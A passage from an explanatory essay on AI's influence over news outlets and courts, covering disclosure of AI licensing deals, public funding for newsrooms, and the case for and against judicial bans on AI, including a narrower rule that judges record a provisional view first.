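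Newspapers could immediately start disclosing AI deals beside relevant stories, at almost no cost. Axios already does so, and NBC added a notice about a reporter's funding after OpenAI complained. There seems to be no direct test of how readers respond to these notices, but experiments on AI use suggest that they may reduce trust somewhat. Notices also cannot alert readers to stories that were never written. An annual list of each outlet's income from AI companies would help more with this, because researchers could compare it with what the outlet had and had not covered.

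Public funding can make a newsroom less dependent on AI companies but expose it to pressure from politicians. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. Funding fixed for many years and distributed by an independent board is harder to use as a threat, though the US case shows that a legislature can still take it back. An endowment is safer, but few newspapers can raise one, and it may not keep them from signing deals with AI companies. The *Guardian*, which has one of the largest endowments in journalism, licenses its work to OpenAI.

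### The case for and against bans

A ban on AI would deal with all these failures at once. It is easy to understand and requires no engineers, statistics or negotiation with vendors. Ho and Martin, who oppose bans as a general policy, accept that a ban can reduce immediate risks in courts that lack secure systems or training.

Critics of court AI bans mainly object that litigants will keep using AI while judges fall behind in understanding it. Bans are also hard to enforce. A clerk can open a chatbot on a phone, and it is unclear whether a ban covers a Google search that begins with an AI summary. Judge Neals's ban did not stop an intern from using ChatGPT, and the two newspapers in Russell and colleagues' study that prohibited AI writing each ran an article flagged for AI use. Anyone who breaks a ban will probably use a personal account, which lacks the protections of an official contract,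 and will have a strong reason not to mention it.

Bans can also discourage permitted uses. Allison Goddard, a California magistrate judge who drafts some orders with AI, says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that orders restricting AI "smell like fear" and may put people off trying the tools at all.

Narrower bans avoid some of these problems. A court could forbid judges to consult AI about the outcome of a case until they have written down a provisional view. This would take a few minutes per case, keep judges practised at reaching their own decisions and make them less likely to defer to a fluent draft. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a judge's use of ChatGPT under a similar condition. If judges kept a dated note of their provisional view in the file, the court could later check how often they changed their minds after consulting the tool, and in which direction.

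The argument about shared errors also supports letting some overseers abstain from AI even if most use it. A fifth of the federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey formally prohibited AI in chambers. If every judge did so, the courts would lose the capacity that AI adds, but while only some do, their rulings can be compared with other judges' rulings. This comparison is rougher than a random sample, because judges who ban AI may differ in other ways. But the courts need do nothing extra to get it, and they would lose it if they required every judge to use the same tool.
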